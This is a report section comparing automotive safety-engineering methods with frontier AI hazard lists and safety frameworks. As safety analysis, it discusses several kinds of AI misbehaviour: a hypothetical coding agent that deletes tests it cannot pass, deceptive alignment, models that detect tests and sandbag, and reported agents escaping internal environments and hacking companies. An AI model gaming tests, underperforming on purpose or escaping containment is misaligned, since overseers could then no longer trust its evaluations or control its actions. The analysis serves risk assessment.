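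## Reusing the automotive method for hazards of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also judge much of their own safety evidence, and they too work from published lists of what could go wrong. These lists have to cover far more than a pedestrian detector's errors, because a frontier model can write software, advise on laboratory work or operate a computer.

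### What the frontier lists contain

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. The part on safety, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, specifies four "systemic risks":

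- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

It separately lists 37 possible sources of such risks. Fourteen are capabilities, ten are propensities (tendencies such as discriminatory bias), and thirteen are "affordances" and other circumstances, such as access to tools.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers eight risks in three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are the effects of widespread use on jobs and human autonomy. A model that helps someone build a weapon therefore poses a systemic risk under the EU code but a malicious-use risk in the report.

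The MIT AI Risk Repository collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. This second scheme is too coarse for choosing a remedy because it would group a failure to detect a man in a reflective jacket with a failure to detect a child in heavy rain, although the two may need different remedies.

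Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers three kinds of misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), along with misalignment and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Google starts from foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in that way. This approach is closer to STPA, which also begins with the accident, than to the Bosch lists. Version 3.1 dates from April, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports on the framework's stricter security levels in September. A team that borrows a capability level should therefore record the framework version.

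### Hazards without a consistent definition

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with established safety engineering. Its main criticism is that the frontier cases consist mostly of arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. In other industries, the safety argument begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired.

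They cite ISO 26262 and a 2010 paper on automotive safety cases, but not ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 or any of the lists of perception concerns. The four frontier lists do not appear to use the automotive lists as a precedent either. The comparison is therefore this report's own, and it is based on similar problems rather than a shared history.

Feakins and colleagues take their definitions from an ISO/IEC guide. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. They find that frontier researchers apply these ideas inconsistently. One influential paper from 2024 covers only catastrophes, meaning "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", while another also includes a model's ability to help make weapons.

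Their example is goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system differs from what they want. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who should decide.

Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and it learns to delete any test it cannot pass. The result might be a broken page on a hobby website or a wrong dose in hospital software. By the ISO/IEC definitions, the badly chosen goal is a hazard in both cases, and only the risk differs. A team can reasonably use a severity threshold to decide which hazards to work on first. But if the team uses it to decide what counts as a hazard, it may never record the website incident, and nobody may check the hospital software for the same fault.

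The paper's case study is not entirely consistent with the paper's definitions. It presents CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, as two hazardous events. Under the definitions, both are hazards, whereas a hazardous event would be something like the model giving somebody a working recipe for a toxin.

### Sorting six frontier entries

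The questions used to sort the Bosch concerns can also sort the hazards listed for frontier models, but only with an extra category for harms and a broader one for model properties.

| Entry | List | What it names | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN attacks or accidents | EU code | Harm | It describes what happens to people, whatever the model contributed |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | EU code | Model property | The model has a skill that somebody could misuse |
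| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | MIT repository | Cause, model property and output | The definition includes faults in development, dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour |
| False or misleading information | MIT repository | Output | Somebody can find it by comparing the answer with the facts |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | MIT repository | Gap in knowledge | A perfect explanation would leave every answer the same |
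| Governance failure | MIT repository | Cause outside the model | Weak oversight may permit a dangerous release, but retraining cannot correct it |

Six entries hand-picked from a database of 1,725 show that frontier lists mix different kinds of problem, as the automotive lists do, but they are weak evidence of how common each kind is in the database.

The entry on cyber capabilities has no counterpart in the automotive lists, because those lists cover functional insufficiencies, which are things a network does badly. The danger in this entry comes from a model's skill, so more training could make it worse.

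The EU code avoids some of the mixing by listing sources separately from risks, but the sources are still of different kinds. "Lack of appropriate infrastructure security" is a missing mitigation, the number of users affects exposure, and a tendency to "hallucinate" is close to a symptom.

### What transfers

#### One causal chain

The SOTIF chain can describe frontier hazards if it has an extra step for human decisions. The examples in the table are illustrative.

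| Step | Pedestrian detector | Coding agent | Misuse of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | No reflective clothing in the training images | A reward that counts only passed tests | Texts on pathogens in the training data |
| Model property | Fails to recognise people in such clothing | Tends to delete tests it cannot pass | Can give expert laboratory advice |
| Trigger | A man in a reflective jacket at night | A bug the agent cannot fix | A request from somebody planning an attack |
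| Output | No box around the man | A deleted test | Accurate instructions |
| Human decision | None in a driverless car | A reviewer approves the change | The attacker follows the instructions |
| Harm | A collision | A patient receives the wrong dose | People fall ill |

Writing out the chain shows where a team could intervene. For the coding agent, the team could change the reward, prevent the agent from editing tests, or train reviewers to look for deletions. An entry called "misalignment" does not distinguish between these options.

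#### Problems apart from mitigations

Google first assesses a model's "inherent" risk without mitigations, then the "residual" risk that remains with them. This separation is useful because the problem remains if a mitigation disappears. For example, if a developer adds a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, somebody who steals the model can run it without the filter and get answers.

#### Named owners

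In safety engineering, a risk owner decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues apply this to CBRN capabilities. The training data is too large for developers to remove every relevant text, but they can train the model on human ratings of its answers and then teach it to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on ratings may make the model more sycophantic (too eager to agree with users), so the risk owner must decide whether to accept that side effect. A hazard log would record the decision and any further action. The EU code similarly requires developers to describe who is responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

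#### Pass criteria

The EU code requires developers to define and justify criteria for acceptable risk. This is the same idea as a verifiable requirement, but current criteria are much less precise than "no misses among 299 pedestrians". Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

For misuse, Google also considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards, in which case releasing its own model probably adds little risk. A carmaker could hardly defend a poor detector by arguing that its competitors' detectors are also poor. The argument makes more sense for misuse because an attacker can choose another model. But it also means that a model could become acceptable without any change to it or its safeguards.

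Feakins and colleagues identify a related obstacle, the lack of established industry standards from which frontier developers could derive safety requirements. Carmakers can at least start from ISO 26262.

### What does not transfer

#### A bounded operating domain

The description of the pedestrian detector's ODD is incomplete, but engineers can use it to decide roughly what to test. A general-purpose model may receive a poem, a tax question and a request to repair a hospital's software within the same minute, and nobody can collect a representative sample of what people might ask it next year.

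Developers can more easily limit what a model can affect. For example, they can deny an agent internet access or require a person to approve each payment. The EU code's affordances are a useful starting point for such limits. These limits would replace only part of an ODD, because a model without tools can still give dangerous advice.

#### Harm without a wrong output

In misuse, unlike in the SOTIF chain, a correct output can lead to harm. A vaccine researcher and a poisoner could ask the same question and both benefit from the same accurate answer, so a test set cannot simply label that answer right or wrong.

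Average failure rates are also less informative when somebody is looking for failures. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Pedestrians do not keep changing their clothes until the detector misses them.

Some harm does not depend on a malicious user. In *AISN #79*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With such agents, the chain of events leading to harm is closer to that of a driverless car, because the system itself takes the dangerous action.

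#### A stable set of capabilities

Retraining can make a pedestrian detector better or worse at its one task, whereas a new version of a general-purpose model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, after a few days of evaluations, the company could no longer rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities.

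An entry that a team reasonably dismissed for one version may therefore matter for the next. Google repeats its full capability assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier justification. This saves work, but it relies on a lighter check to detect the change. New tools can also matter even if nobody retrains the model, and the EU code treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a different version.

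#### The same behaviour in tests and in use

A detector may perform differently on a test track because the images differ from those on the road, not because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, among the areas it is researching. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test awareness and sandbagging in its CBRN assessment.

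This can invalidate the statistics used for the detector. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it believes are real but never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of 3,000 test tasks, it will misbehave in about six tasks. The measured rate is then 0.2%, a tenth of the real one. If it recognises all 3,000, it will not misbehave in any of them, and the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 0.1%. A larger test of the same kind would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

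In the sorting test, sandbagging is a model property that creates a gap in knowledge. It also affects how much weight different kinds of evidence deserve. Rueß and Burton want more evidence about the finished product, while Feakins and colleagues want more about decisions during development. Evidence about development becomes more important when a model may recognise tests, although careful development cannot prove that the model is safe either.

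### Are checklists suitable at all?

One objection to reusing the automotive method is that a checklist fixes attention on known hazards while the models keep changing. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into "hard standards" because they are rigid, and a safety case has to change with the system. They also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in documents to confirm a decision they have already made.

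Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection to safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that writing them has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may look harder for reasons to release the model than for reasons to stop.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. The same reply works for a concern list if the team treats it as a hazard log and keeps it updated. The EU code partly supports this use, since it describes its risk sources as non-exhaustive and requires developers to look beyond the four specified risks. The reply is weaker if a regulator or manager accepts a completed list as sufficient grounds for release.

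The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of both views. A year earlier, the EU code had listed offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous operation, evasion of human oversight and "colluding" with other AI models as possible sources of risk. The list did contain relevant entries, though such matches are easy to find in hindsight. A developer could have discussed every entry and still had no evidence that its internal environment would contain the agents.
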